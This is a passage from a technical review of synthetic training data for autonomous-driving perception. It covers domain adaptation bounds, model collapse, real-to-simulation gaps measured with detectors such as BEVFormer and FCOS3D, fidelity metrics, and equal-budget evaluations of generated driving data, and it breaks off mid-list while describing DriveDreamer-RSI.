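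In training, the weights give night scenes their proper importance but do not add any. If only ten images represent all sandstorms, a large weight also magnifies the peculiarities of those ten. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that weighted estimates have high variance when the overlap between P and Q is small, and that plain reweighting is inapplicable when there is no overlap. For an absent condition, p(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined and there is no example to apply it to. A generator with outside information can supply examples of an absent condition and add variety to a rare one.

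Coverage matters just as much for the synthetic data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) studies classifiers trained only on synthetic data, assuming correct labels. If the synthetic distribution covers everything that occurs in reality, and no part of it too thinly, the usual guarantees of learning theory carry over to real data. If it misses a region, a sufficiently flexible model can be almost perfect on synthetic data and wrong almost everywhere in that region. No number of synthetic test images can reveal this failure. It can occur even when the Wasserstein distance between the synthetic and real distributions is tiny, because generated images can lie very close to real ones without coinciding with them.

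To show that low error on synthetic images does not by itself guarantee low error on real ones, Odunlami and colleagues used 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs. They deliberately built a classifier that was wrong on at most 0.5% of the generated images but on 99.25% of the real ones. But among networks trained in the ordinary way, those that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones. For models whose output changes only gradually with the input, low error on synthetic images does guarantee low error on real ones, as long as few real examples lie far from every synthetic one.

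### The domain adaptation bound, term by term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, relate a classifier's error on target data to quantities that a developer can partly measure. For a yes-or-no classifier h, trained on a source domain S and used in a target domain T, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + 4 √[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

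- ε_T(h) is the error in the target domain, such as real fog, and ε_S(h) is the error in the source domain, such as simulated fog. Labelled source data are enough to estimate ε_S(h).
- The divergence d reflects how differently pairs of models from the same family can disagree in the two domains. A developer can approximate it by training a second classifier to tell source images from target images, which takes no object labels. If that classifier errs at a rate e on equal numbers of both, d is 2 × (1 − 2e). It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs.
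- The square root allows for having only m unlabelled images from each domain. D is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models of this family can label in every possible way.
- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single model of the family can reach.

Suppose a detector errs on 2% of simulated images, and the second classifier confuses real and simulated images 10% of the time. Then ½ d is 0.8, and the bound permits an error of 82% on real images before the last two terms are added. With a VC dimension of only 1,000 and 100,000 images from each domain, the square-root term is about 2, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. For modern networks, the bound therefore helps identify what can go wrong but gives no useful numerical guarantee. The divergence can also overstate how much the difference between domains affects the detector. For example, unnaturally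 clean asphalt makes simulated streets easy to recognise, even if asphalt has no effect on the detector's output.

Suppose a simulator labels every pedestrian behind a parked van, but the people who label real images leave hidden pedestrians out. No model can satisfy both rules, so the term λ is large, and adding more simulated images will not reduce it. Unlabelled real images can't be used to detect this conflict, because it lies in the labels.

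A few labelled target examples can also help in training. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted sum, t × (target error) + (1 − t) × (source error), and prove that the sum differs from the true target error by at most (1 − t)(½ d + λ). Raising t reduces this mismatch but makes training depend more on the small target set. With 300 real fog images and 30,000 synthetic ones, counting every image equally makes t about 1%. The best t depends on the divergence, the sample sizes and the model's complexity, and often gives each real image more weight than each synthetic one.

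These bounds limit what can go wrong, but they can't be used to predict when augmentation will work. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) describes the question of when synthetic data improve generalisation to new conditions as a central open problem.

### Model collapse

Training generators on the output of earlier generators carries a different risk. Shumailov et al. (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the resulting decline *model collapse*. Each generation adds errors from finite samples, the limits of the model and imperfect training. Rare events disappear first, and after many generations the output may have little variety.

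Sampling alone can cause the early losses. If an event has probability q, a sample of M examples omits it with probability (1 − q)^M. For a one-in-10,000 event and 10,000 examples, this is about 37%. A new generator trained only on a sample that omits the event learns nothing about it, and neither do its successors. This is a problem for safety-critical perception because rare events tend to be lost first, and they are often the reason for generating data.

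Shumailov and colleagues replaced all or most of the real data in each generation. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in an experiment with a language model, performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that data usually accumulate. For linear regression they compared the two cases exactly. If each generation's data replace the last, the test error after n generations is n times the initial error. If all data accumulate, the factor is

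1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² ≤ π²/6 ≈ 1.64

When data accumulate across generations, the i-th generation makes up 1/i of the total, so its noise adds 1/i² as much to the squared error as the first generation's noise did. After ten generations, the squared error is about 1.55 times its first-generation value, compared with 10 times if each generation's data replace the previous data.

Accumulation also prevented collapse in their experiments with text and molecules. With images of faces, the error kept rising, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to vanish. A generator of driving scenes that lost similar details might still produce realistic streets, but with no wheelchairs in them.

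A bounded error can still exceed the error from real data alone, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes. Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. *Position* (2025) shows that the same accumulating regression counts as collapse under one published definition but not under others. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. That result concerns whether more data keeps helping, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit over generations.

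The accumulation argument has limits for labels too. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a classifier whose new training inputs are all real, with some labelled by its previous version. A car fleet that labels its own recordings is in a similar position. Once the old model supplies more than half of the new labels, ordinary training can stall, even as data accumulate. Amin and colleagues prove that other algorithms can still learn the correct rule, ignoring the computation required.

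An outside check can break the loop by adding information. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The generated digits degraded without filtering but became sharper when a verifier rejected poor samples. In their linear model, however, repeated retraining makes the estimates converge to the verifier's, so a biased verifier eventually halts or reverses the gains. Checking generated images with an existing detector, as described earlier, carries this risk.

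Collapse becomes a concern when generated images enter the next generator's training set, or when old models label the new data. A developer who generates one batch of images, adds it to a fixed set of recordings and trains a detector does not create this feedback loop.

### The circular dependency

Synthetic data succeeds if it lowers the error on Q, but a developer needs labelled examples from Q to estimate that error. Developers usually turn to synthetic data because they have too few such examples. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. They describe a hospital that augments its data and finds an improvement in its own cross-validation. The improvement may vanish or reverse at another hospital with different patients, and the first hospital cannot detect this from its own data. Synthetic test images don't solve the problem, because a generator that draws fog wrongly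 in training images will also draw it wrongly in test images.

Testing takes fewer examples than training. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that a developer might have hundreds of target examples, which is enough for validation, when training would take thousands. The number needed for validation depends on the size of the improvement and the precision required. Without any labelled target data, a developer cannot reliably tell whether augmentation has helped or done harm.

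The developer could also use the same few hundred images to teach the generator how fog looks through the car's own camera, but they could then no longer serve as an independent test. Unlabelled target images reduce this conflict, because the generator can learn from them while the developer keeps the labelled ones for testing.

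## Do perception models read synthetic scenes as they read real ones?

Ben-David and colleagues' bound on the target error grows with the difference in how models behave in the two domains. A developer can measure that difference directly for a single model if every synthetic image has a real counterpart showing the same scene from the same place.

A network can respond differently to a synthetic image than to a real one, even if the synthetic image looks real to a person. People look for objects and ignore faint differences in texture, sharpness or sensor noise, but these differences change the pixel values from which the network computes its output. A network trained only on real recordings has weights fitted to the textures and noise in those recordings. If a renderer smooths every surface slightly, the effects can add up through the layers until the confidence score for a pedestrian falls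 below the detection threshold.

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) gives a condition under which a network must respond similarly to a synthetic image and its real counterpart. If no change to the synthetic image smaller than a radius r alters the network's output by more than some tolerance, then a real image within r of the synthetic one produces the same output to within that tolerance. But adversarial patterns show that r can be much smaller than the pixel differences between a photograph and a good rendering, so photo-realism does little to guarantee that the outputs agree.

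The *real-to-simulation gap* is the difference in a model's output between a real image and its synthetic counterpart. For detectors, researchers often express it as a relative loss of score:

gap = (score on real images − score on synthetic images) / score on real images

A detector can score the same on real and rendered images but behave differently on them. Suppose a scene contains ten pedestrians, and the detector finds numbers 1 to 8 in the real images and numbers 3 to 10 in the rendered ones. Recall is 80% on both, so the gap is zero, but the results differ for four of the ten pedestrians.

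*Detection agreement* reveals this. The evaluator treats the detections on real images as ground truth and scores the detections on rendered images against them, then swaps the roles and averages the two scores. In the example, six of eight detections match in each direction, so agreement, scored by recall, is 75%. Agreement measures whether the model behaves the same way on rendered images as on real ones, mistakes included, so a detector that missed the same people in both sets would reach 100%, however many it missed.

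### The NeuRAD experiment of 2024

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) was the first large study of this gap for neural rendering. Lindström, Hess and colleagues used the nuScenes dataset and NeuRAD, then the leading neural radiance field for driving scenes. They kept 111 validation scenes from daytime drives without heavy rain, because no neural renderer for driving could handle lens flare or water spray. NeuRAD was trained on some frames from each scene and then rendered the others, so every rendering could be compared with a real photograph.

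Three of the models detect objects in 3D. FCOS3D processes one camera image at a time, while PETR and BEVFormer combine images from several cameras. A fourth model, MapTRv2, draws lane dividers, road edges and crossings. All four were trained only on real images. Detection agreement is based on NDS for the detectors and on mAP for the map model.

| Model | mAP on real images | mAP on renderings | Gap | Detection agreement |
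|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 71.8 |

The same renderer produced the images for all three detectors, so the gap depends on the model as well as on the images. PETR and BEVFormer score almost the same on real images, but PETR loses twice as much on the renderings. NDS fell less than mAP (by 28% for FCOS3D), so most of the drop came from missed or spurious objects, while the boxes around detected objects remained fairly accurate. The map model may have done better because NeuRAD often renders the static parts of a scene more accurately than the moving ones.

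Lindström and colleagues then tried to make the models less sensitive to the renderer's flaws by fine-tuning each one in three ways. The first added noise, blur, colour changes and reduced resolution to real images. The second mixed in NeuRAD renderings of some training scenes. The third used an image-to-image network to add typical NeuRAD flaws to real images, which takes much less computation than reconstructing a scene. Each cell below gives mAP on real images, then on renderings.

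| Fine-tuning | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 / 13.5 | 38.6 / 20.2 | 38.4 / 29.1 |
| Noise, blur and colour | 32.5 / 13.5 | 34.0 / 20.4 | 38.9 / 31.0 |
| NeuRAD renderings | 31.2 / 23.5 | 35.1 / 29.3 | 38.5 / 31.7 |
| Imitated NeuRAD flaws | 32.5 / 24.5 | 31.4 / 26.1 | 37.5 / 33.0 |

Ordinary noise and blur did not improve FCOS3D, whereas fine-tuning on NeuRAD renderings raised its score on rendered images by 74% and lowered its score on real ones by one point. Lindström and colleagues conclude that such fine-tuning does little or no harm on real data. That holds for FCOS3D and BEVFormer, but PETR lost between 3.5 and 7.2 points, in the worst case almost a fifth of its score. Fine-tuning also cannot help a detector find what the renderer has lost, such as a pedestrian who has blended into the background.

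### Image quality scores as predictors

It would be convenient to predict the gap from the images alone. Four scores are common:

- PSNR, in decibels, is 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images.
- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows.
- LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the resulting features.
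- FID compares the mean and spread of such features over two whole collections of images, so it needs no matching pairs.

Lindström and colleagues averaged each score over a driving sequence and compared it with BEVFormer's detection agreement. All four scores correlated with agreement, LPIPS and FID most strongly. But the result comes from one renderer and one detector. Crowded scenes may also be hard both to render and to interpret, which would produce a correlation even if image quality itself had little effect.

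These scores also distinguish poorly between levels of image damage. In *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025), PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS worsened sharply after minimal blurring and then hardly changed as the blur increased. A newer score, DreamSim, separated the levels better, but the benchmark's standard for it was agreement with human opinion, which may differ from a detector's response.

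### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests mostly use other models and smaller samples, so they do not show how much the 2024 gap has narrowed. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tested UniAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images, on images from four neural simulators. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 metres with real images and ranged from 0.82 metres, with the paper's own simulator, to 1.15 metres with simulated ones. Similar average errors, like equal mAP scores, can hide differences in individual scenes, so UniAD may not have chosen the same path from the real and simulated images.

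How closely simulated sensor input matches real input depends on the type of simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes tests with a small-scale vehicle. Pure simulation matched the real camera input poorly, and its lidar depths for obstacles were off by 11 centimetres on average and by more than a metre at worst. Mixed reality, in which a physical vehicle drives among virtual objects, came closer to the real input for both sensors.

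Perception and planning can also respond differently to synthetic scenes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) took a planner trained on real data and ran it on views rendered with Gaussian splatting. Between two sets of synthetic views, the accuracy of the planner's map of its surroundings changed little, but its planning score fell more, so a perception test alone would have missed most of the fall. The paper attributes the fall mainly to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations.

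A high agreement rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports 89% agreement between rendered and real images for a system that describes a car's interior. The researchers restaged rendered scenes in a real vehicle, with a doll as the baby, and obtained 53 image pairs. They counted a feature as agreeing if the system was right on both images or wrong on both. But a system that is right 90% of the time on each kind of image, with unrelated errors, would agree on 82% of features (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The breakdown by feature is more useful. The system's answers about phones and emotions seldom differed between the two kinds of image, but it often made mistakes when there was luggage in the back or the driver wore a seat belt over a black shirt.

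Some developers now include a similar check when evaluating a generator. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a driving world model, runs a detector on the generated video and the corresponding real video, then compares boxes and object counts. It calls these scores diagnostic proxies and does not treat them as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

### Away from the recorded path

A simulated swerve moves the camera to places where the recording car never went. Standard tests of Gaussian splatting hardly cover this case, because they hold out every eighth image of a sequence, so each test view lies between two training images.

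Jia and Appia (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much testing on in-between views inflates a reconstruction's score. For each scene, they trained two models on equal numbers of images, withholding every eighth image from one and the same number of images from a single continuous sector from the other. On ten photographed scenes, the original splatting method averaged 27.2 decibels on the in-between views and 21.3 in the unseen sector. A fall of 5.8 decibels means that the squared pixel error is almost four times as large. Across 16 scenes and three splatting methods, the fall ranged from about 3 to 12 decibels, while the methods typically differed by less than 2.5.

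The difference was still 5.8 decibels on 31 images that fell in both test sets, so it did not arise simply because the views in the missing sector were harder. Quality fell as the angle to the nearest training view grew. A neural radiance field showed the same pattern, with an average loss of 3.7 decibels on nine scenes. Changes to the training procedure recovered less than 0.2 decibels, so the remedy is mainly to record more viewpoints.

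Jia and Appia used gardens, kitchens and similar scenes rather than driving recordings, but driving tests gave similar results. *DriveSplat* (2025) reports that five reconstruction methods had FIDs of 36 to 42 with the camera shifted one metre sideways, 50 to 62 at two metres and about 150 at five metres. Lindström and colleagues measured the effect on detectors they had already fine-tuned on imitated NeuRAD flaws. BEVFormer's detection agreement fell from 77.4 on the recorded path to 68.3 at one metre and 59.5 at two. FCOS3D's fell from 61.6 on the recorded path to 39.7 at two metres.

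When a reconstructed scene is viewed from the next lane, the errors are largest for nearby vehicles, which matter most in a swerve. If a vehicle stays 10 metres ahead of the recording car in the same lane, the front camera records only its rear. A full lane change moves the viewpoint about 3.5 metres sideways. This turns the line of sight by about 19 degrees and brings the vehicle's side into view, but the reconstruction has no data on that side. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the angle is only 4 degrees, so less of its side is visible.

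Part of the loss comes from gaps in the training data rather than from poor rendering. When Lindström and colleagues moved the camera two metres to the left, so that the car should have straddled the road edge, MapTRv2 still drew the car inside the edge. Cars rarely drive there, so the model's training data held few such views. After the researchers added imperfect renderings from rotated cameras to the training set, MapTRv2's mAP on views at right angles to the original rose from 5.2 to 17.3 on test streets that were absent from training. On real images it rose from 26.6 to 27.5.

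Newer methods try to repair off-path views. *ConFixGS* (2026) uses a diffusion model to correct the reconstruction, and its renderings look stable at offsets of one and three metres, although the evidence is a set of example images. *EVolSplat4D* (2026) keeps nearby structures such as lane markings clear at a three-metre offset, but its fast version, which skips fitting to the individual scene, loses quality in the background. A diffusion model fills unseen surfaces with plausible detail, which can be wrong even when it looks sharp. A developer could check a simulated lane change by recording the same street again from the neighbouring lane and comparing the static parts of the scene with the rendering.

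### Fidelity that depends on safety

Some differences between a real image and a synthetic one do not affect safety. For example, a detector may miss a badly rendered pedestrian in the synthetic image but find the same person in the real one, which does not matter if the pedestrian is 200 metres away and the car is moving slowly. Cheng and colleagues therefore define fidelity at four levels. A synthetic image may match its real counterpart in its pixels, in the network's internal features, in the network's output, or only in the part of the output that affects safety. They call the last level *safety-aware fidelity*.

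Suppose a scene contains a near car and a distant one, and only the near car matters for emergency braking. If the detector finds both cars in the real image but only the near one in the synthetic image, the synthetic image still has safety-aware fidelity. If the detector misses the near car in the real image but finds it in the synthetic one, the synthetic image lacks this fidelity, and a virtual test would not reveal a real danger. If the detector misses the near car in both, the synthetic image has safety-aware fidelity because the test reproduces the failure.

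Cheng and colleagues tested this on 90 real images from the driving dataset KITTI. They made three synthetic versions of each image and ran three detectors on the real and synthetic images. As a rough substitute for a safety analysis, they ignored objects that looked small and counted the remaining objects that a detector found in only one image of a real-synthetic pair. They then adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images to reduce that count. For one detector and one type of synthetic image, the count ranged from 130 at the worst setting to 105 at the best.

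The best setting varied between detectors, so a carmaker would have to repeat the adjustment after replacing its detector. It also often differed from the setting that made the outputs as a whole most similar. The gains may be smaller on new scenes, because Cheng and colleagues chose the settings and counted the errors on the same 90 images.

### Decisive features

A model can produce the same output for a real image and its synthetic twin while relying on different features in each. For example, a steering model might follow the lane markings in the real image and an oddly coloured strip of sky in the synthetic one. The test would pass without exercising the part of the model that is used on real roads. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Decisive Feature Fidelity* (DFF) to detect this.

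Software first looks for a small change to an image that shifts the model's output. In the most recent version, it starts from image x and searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

(s(x′) − target)² + w × mean|x′ − x| + λ × TV(x′)

Here s is the model's output as a single number, such as the steering value, and the target lies 0.1 away from s(x). The second term keeps the change small, and TV, the total variation, keeps the altered image smooth. The size of the change at each pixel, |x′ − x|, forms a map M of the decisive regions. The software averages each map down to a 16 × 16 grid and compares the two:

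DFF = (1/256) × Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)²

A lower DFF means that the model relied on more similar evidence in the two images. For a single image pair, Safaei and colleagues tuned a generator so that a model would mark the same drivable area in the synthetic image as in its real KITTI counterpart. The output error fell by 74%, but DFF rose by 16%. Across a larger set of untuned pairs, output agreement and DFF were only weakly related.

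A weak relation could also mean that DFF is mostly noise, so the measure needed a test with a known answer. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues supplied one in November in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026). They trained one copy of a steering model to take the answer from a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. On 60 new frames, both copies' outputs matched the original model's equally well. The first copy's decisive map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, and its DFF from the original was 2.1 times the second copy's. DFF can therefore detect when a model gets the right answer on the wrong basis, at least for steering. A similar test for the models that mark drivable areas and lane lines did not work.

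The other results are less favourable. Safaei and colleagues searched 96 image pairs and ten generators for cases in which the images and outputs matched well but the decisive maps did not. They found such cases in 14.8% of evaluations, compared with about 13.5% expected by chance. Using DFF to guide the training of a generator brought no significant improvement, contrary to their earlier paper. When they computed the maps by a second method, the two versions of the measure agreed closely for drivable areas (a rank correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). DFF can pick out image pairs for a person to inspect, but it depends too much on how the maps are computed to rank generators.

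### Shortcuts from synthetic artefacts

Training on synthetic images can teach a model to rely on the wrong evidence, such as the unusually sharp outlines that a renderer may draw around people. Similarly, if every pasted child in a training set has a faint seam around it and nothing else does, the network may learn to detect seams and miss real children. Texture and rendering style can also mislead it, for instance if all the night scenes with pedestrians are rendered and all the empty ones are photographs. A simple precaution is to paste in other objects and render empty streets too, so that these artefacts no longer predict the label.

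Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use something that developers usually throw away. The software that composes an image can record where each pixel came from. Let the mask M be 1 on the pixels of the target object and 0 elsewhere, and let f be the model's score for the correct class. The gradient ∇f gives the change in that score for a small change in each pixel. Nagano and colleagues add a penalty to the usual classification loss:

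loss = classification loss + α × ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f‖²

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the penalty grows when pixels outside the object influence the score. The mask is exact when the software pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. If a generative model has redrawn the background, the software estimates the mask by comparing the image before and after and treating the pixels that changed most as background.

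The largest gain came on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background misleadingly suggests the type of bird. Accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with generated backgrounds, and 80.7% with both generated backgrounds and the penalty. On two other image collections, the penalty added less than one percentage point. In a test of how well a model locates birds, accuracy was 62.3% without the penalty and 65.1% with it, but 60.5% with random masks. Making the object area in the masks up to 30% too large or too small lowered image classification accuracy by less than one point.

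Nagano and colleagues' tests covered birds, wild animals and human actions, but no driving scenes. The penalty could hurt a road detector that rightly uses context, such as one that treats a blurred shape as more likely to be a pedestrian at a crossing. It also offers little protection against the seam around a synthetic child pasted into a real street. In the Waterbirds images, the penalty steers the model away from the synthetic pixels because they are in the background. The pasted child is the target object, so the penalty steers the model towards the synthetic pixels, including the artefacts.

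## Does synthetic data improve detection in the real world?

A developer can test whether synthetic images help by training one detector on real images alone and another on real and synthetic images, then scoring both on real recordings. The result depends heavily on how long each detector trains. In an *equal-budget comparison*, both train for the same number of steps, so extra training cannot explain a difference in their scores. Some published gains disappear in such comparisons, and most of the rest are small.

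### Gains that came from longer training

Zeng and colleagues, who built the object-insertion method Dream4Drive, found that earlier studies usually trained a detector on synthetic images and then fine-tuned it on real ones, giving it twice as many epochs as the real-only detector it was compared with. On nuScenes, a detector trained on the 28,130 real samples for the normal number of epochs scored 34.5 mAP. Detectors that also used synthetic data from two earlier generators, Panacea and SubjectDrive, scored 37.1 and 38.1. But the real-only detector scored 38.4 when Zeng and colleagues doubled its epochs, so longer training can explain the entire apparent gain from synthetic data.

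They then added their own 420 synthetic samples and gave both detectors the same number of epochs.

| Image size | Epochs | mAP, real only | mAP, with 420 samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 512 | Normal | 34.5 | 36.1 | 1.6 |
| 256 × 512 | Doubled | 38.4 | 38.7 | 0.3 |
| 512 × 768 | Normal | 36.1 | 40.7 | 4.6 |
| 512 × 768 | Doubled | 42.2 | 43.6 | 1.4 |
| 512 × 768 | Tripled | 43.1 | 44.5 | 1.4 |

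The training budgets are nearly equal, because the 420 synthetic samples lengthen an epoch by only 1.5%. The largest gains are where the real-only detector had not finished learning. But at the larger image size, the detector with synthetic samples scored higher with double the epochs than the real-only detector did with triple, so more training on the real data would not easily have made up the difference.

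Zeng and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. They did choose the seven scenes for insertion three separate times, and mAP changed by at most 0.2 points. A gain of 0.3 points is therefore hard to tell from chance, while a gain of 1.4 is harder to dismiss. Results for single classes are less reliable. Average precision for bicycles rose by 3.4 points with doubled epochs but fell by 1.5 with tripled epochs. At tripled epochs, three classes of large vehicles (buses, trailers and construction vehicles) contributed 10.9 of the 13.1 points that the ten classes gained in total, while pedestrians contributed 1.3.

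More data of the same kind did not help. When Zeng and colleagues used 35 scenes instead of seven, mAP at doubled epochs fell from 43.6 to 42.3, almost back to the real-only score. Adding rain or night versions of the 420 samples to the originals raised mAP by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The realism of the inserted objects seems to matter more with longer training. Simply pasting objects in gave 4.0 of the 4.6 points at the normal number of epochs but nothing at triple that number.

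Hu and colleagues used the weather generator AutoAWG to add sunny, rainy and night frames to the nuScenes training set, and the mAP of a camera-based detector rose from 35.53 to 37.52. This gain is about half of the 3.9 points that Zeng and colleagues obtained at the smaller image size just by training for longer. Showing that the generated weather closed a gap would require a matched training schedule and separate scores for rain and night.

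### A digital twin of two Korean districts

A detector trained in one place often does worse in another. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, measured this gap on daytime city drives in South Korea. Their target region consists of two districts, Sangam and Pangyo. The detector DETR3D scored 48.83 mAP there after training on about 24,000 real frames from the region. After training on about 47,000 real frames from other areas, nearly twice as many, it scored 39.98, almost nine points lower.

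To fill this gap, the researchers used a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of both districts' roads, buildings and terrain. (Three of the five authors worked for MORAI, which makes the simulator.) Their software finds the route of each recorded drive in the copy and replaces every labelled vehicle with the most similar 3D model from a library. It also estimates where the sensors sat on the car, to render each scene from the original photograph's viewpoint. A diffusion model learns from these pairs of renderings and photographs to turn renderings into realistic images, and can then convert drives that exist only in the simulator.

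The FCOS3D detector scored 6.86 mAP on real images when trained on the raw renderings alone, compared with 33.94 when trained on the converted versions of the same scenes. Lim and colleagues then replaced real frames with converted ones in steps, keeping the total number of frames fixed.

| Real : synthetic | mAP | Share of real-only mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 37.59 | 100% |
| 90 : 10 | 37.67 | 100.2% |
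| 75 : 25 | 36.68 | 97.6% |
| 50 : 50 | 36.13 | 96.1% |
| 25 : 75 | 34.84 | 92.7% |
| 10 : 90 | 34.30 | 91.2% |
| 0 : 100 | 33.94 | 90.3% |

When trained on converted frames and no real images, the detector kept 90% of its mAP. This was better than expected from a test of the real-to-simulation gap, in which three detectors trained on real images scored 31% to 41% lower on the converted frames than on the real ones.

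The 90% of performance in the last row still depended on real data. The diffusion model was trained on real frames from the target region, and the software used the labels from those frames to place the vehicles. The table therefore measures how much of the information in those frames remains after conversion to synthetic data, so it does not show how much recording and labelling a developer would save in a new district.

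In a separate test, Lim and colleagues kept all the real frames, added the converted copies and halved the number of epochs, which kept the amount of training equal. FCOS3D's mAP rose from 37.59 to 38.60. The copies show the same vehicles in the same positions, so the researchers attribute the gain to new colours, textures and lighting.

### A higher average and a loss at close range

Lim and colleagues also combined the real frames from other areas with two sets of generated frames: the converted recordings and about 28,000 frames from new simulated drives. They broke the results down by distance for DETR3D and another detector, PETR. Each cell gives mAP in the target region for DETR3D, then PETR.

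| Training data | All distances | Under 15 m | 15–30 m | 30–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, target region | 48.83 / 55.23 | 86.88 / 88.27 | 58.63 / 63.55 | 29.86 / 37.94 |
| Real, other areas | 39.98 / 50.59 | 84.33 / 89.55 | 48.92 / 58.42 | 23.56 / 32.31 |
| Generated only | 45.50 / 49.07 | 81.67 / 83.54 | 52.64 / 55.46 | 27.45 / 30.87 |
| Real, other areas, plus generated | 51.02 / 55.79 | 84.68 / 89.84 | 57.89 / 63.91 | 33.55 / 37.57 |

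The combination beat real data from the target region by 2.19 points on DETR3D and 0.56 on PETR. DETR3D's average rose because it detected vehicles between 30 and 50 metres better, but within 15 metres it was 2.20 points worse, a loss that overall mAP does not show. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 15 metres in about 1.1 seconds, so a developer might reasonably reject a detector that loses accuracy at that range to gain it farther away.

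The cause of the close-range loss is unclear. Lim and colleagues gave distant vehicles extra weight when training the diffusion model, because such vehicles fill few pixels, and this may have favoured long-range detection. But PETR showed the opposite pattern with the same images, gaining 1.57 points within 15 metres and losing 0.37 beyond 30. The loss also depends on the baseline, since the combination did slightly better at close range on both detectors than real data from other areas alone.

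These runs are not an equal-budget comparison, because the combined set has about 99,000 frames, four times as many as the real set from the target region. Lim and colleagues report no training schedule or repeated runs for this experiment. They also did not train a detector on both real sets together, about 71,000 frames, so the result shows that generated frames improved on real data from other areas, but not that they would help a developer who already had both real sets. The scores cover only cars, buses and trucks, not pedestrians or cyclists.

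### Views from roadside cameras

*Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AnyR2V, a system that turns recordings from roadside cameras and lidars at a junction into training images from the viewpoint of any passing vehicle. AnyR2V merges successive lidar scans into a 3D scene in which each vehicle or person follows its recorded path. It renders this incomplete scene from the chosen vehicle's position, and a video model fills in what the roadside sensors missed. The system converts the roadside 3D boxes to that vehicle's coordinates and uses them as labels.

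The researchers recorded 89 traffic sequences at one junction, where they also drove a car with seven cameras. They added different amounts of generated data to the car's real images and evaluated three detectors on its real test recordings. Each percentage is the number of generated frames relative to the number of real ones.

| Generated frames added | BEVFormer | StreamPETR | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
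| None | 44.5 | 42.0 | 44.3 |
| 10% | 44.6 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| 20% | 46.0 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| 50% | 47.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 |
| 60% | 45.9 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| 100% | 45.8 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

Every mixture of real and synthetic data beat real data alone, and at 50% the gains were 3.3 to 3.4 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report the detectors' training schedules, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from extra training. If the number of epochs stayed fixed, the detectors at 50% trained for 50% more steps than the real-only ones. Between 50% and 60%, BEVFormer lost 1.9 points and CAPE 2.2, a large drop for such a small change in the data. With no repeated runs, chance may account for part of that drop, and so for part of the peak at 50%.

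The average again hides differences between classes. For BEVFormer at 50%, average precision rose by 12.3 points for motorcycles, 7.0 for bicycles and 6.0 for barriers, a total of 25.3. But mAP across all six classes rose by 3.3 points, a total of only 19.8, so cars, buses and pedestrians must have lost about 5.5 points between them. The published figures do not show which of the three became worse. For the other two detectors, the same calculation gives a combined gain for these three classes.

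All the training and test recordings come from one junction, so the experiment tests whether generated views help a detector in the same place it was trained. A robotaxi company might still find this useful at a dangerous crossing on its route. AnyR2V also treats pedestrians as rigid shapes, though Zhang, Wang and colleagues say they could model moving limbs instead.

### Generation aimed at the detector's weak spots

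Most generators produce more of whatever the dataset already contains. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, instead let the detector's errors determine what to generate. Each round has four steps:

1. The software scores the current detector on the 150 nuScenes validation scenes, picks the 75 worst and notes up to four classes that the detector handles poorly in each.
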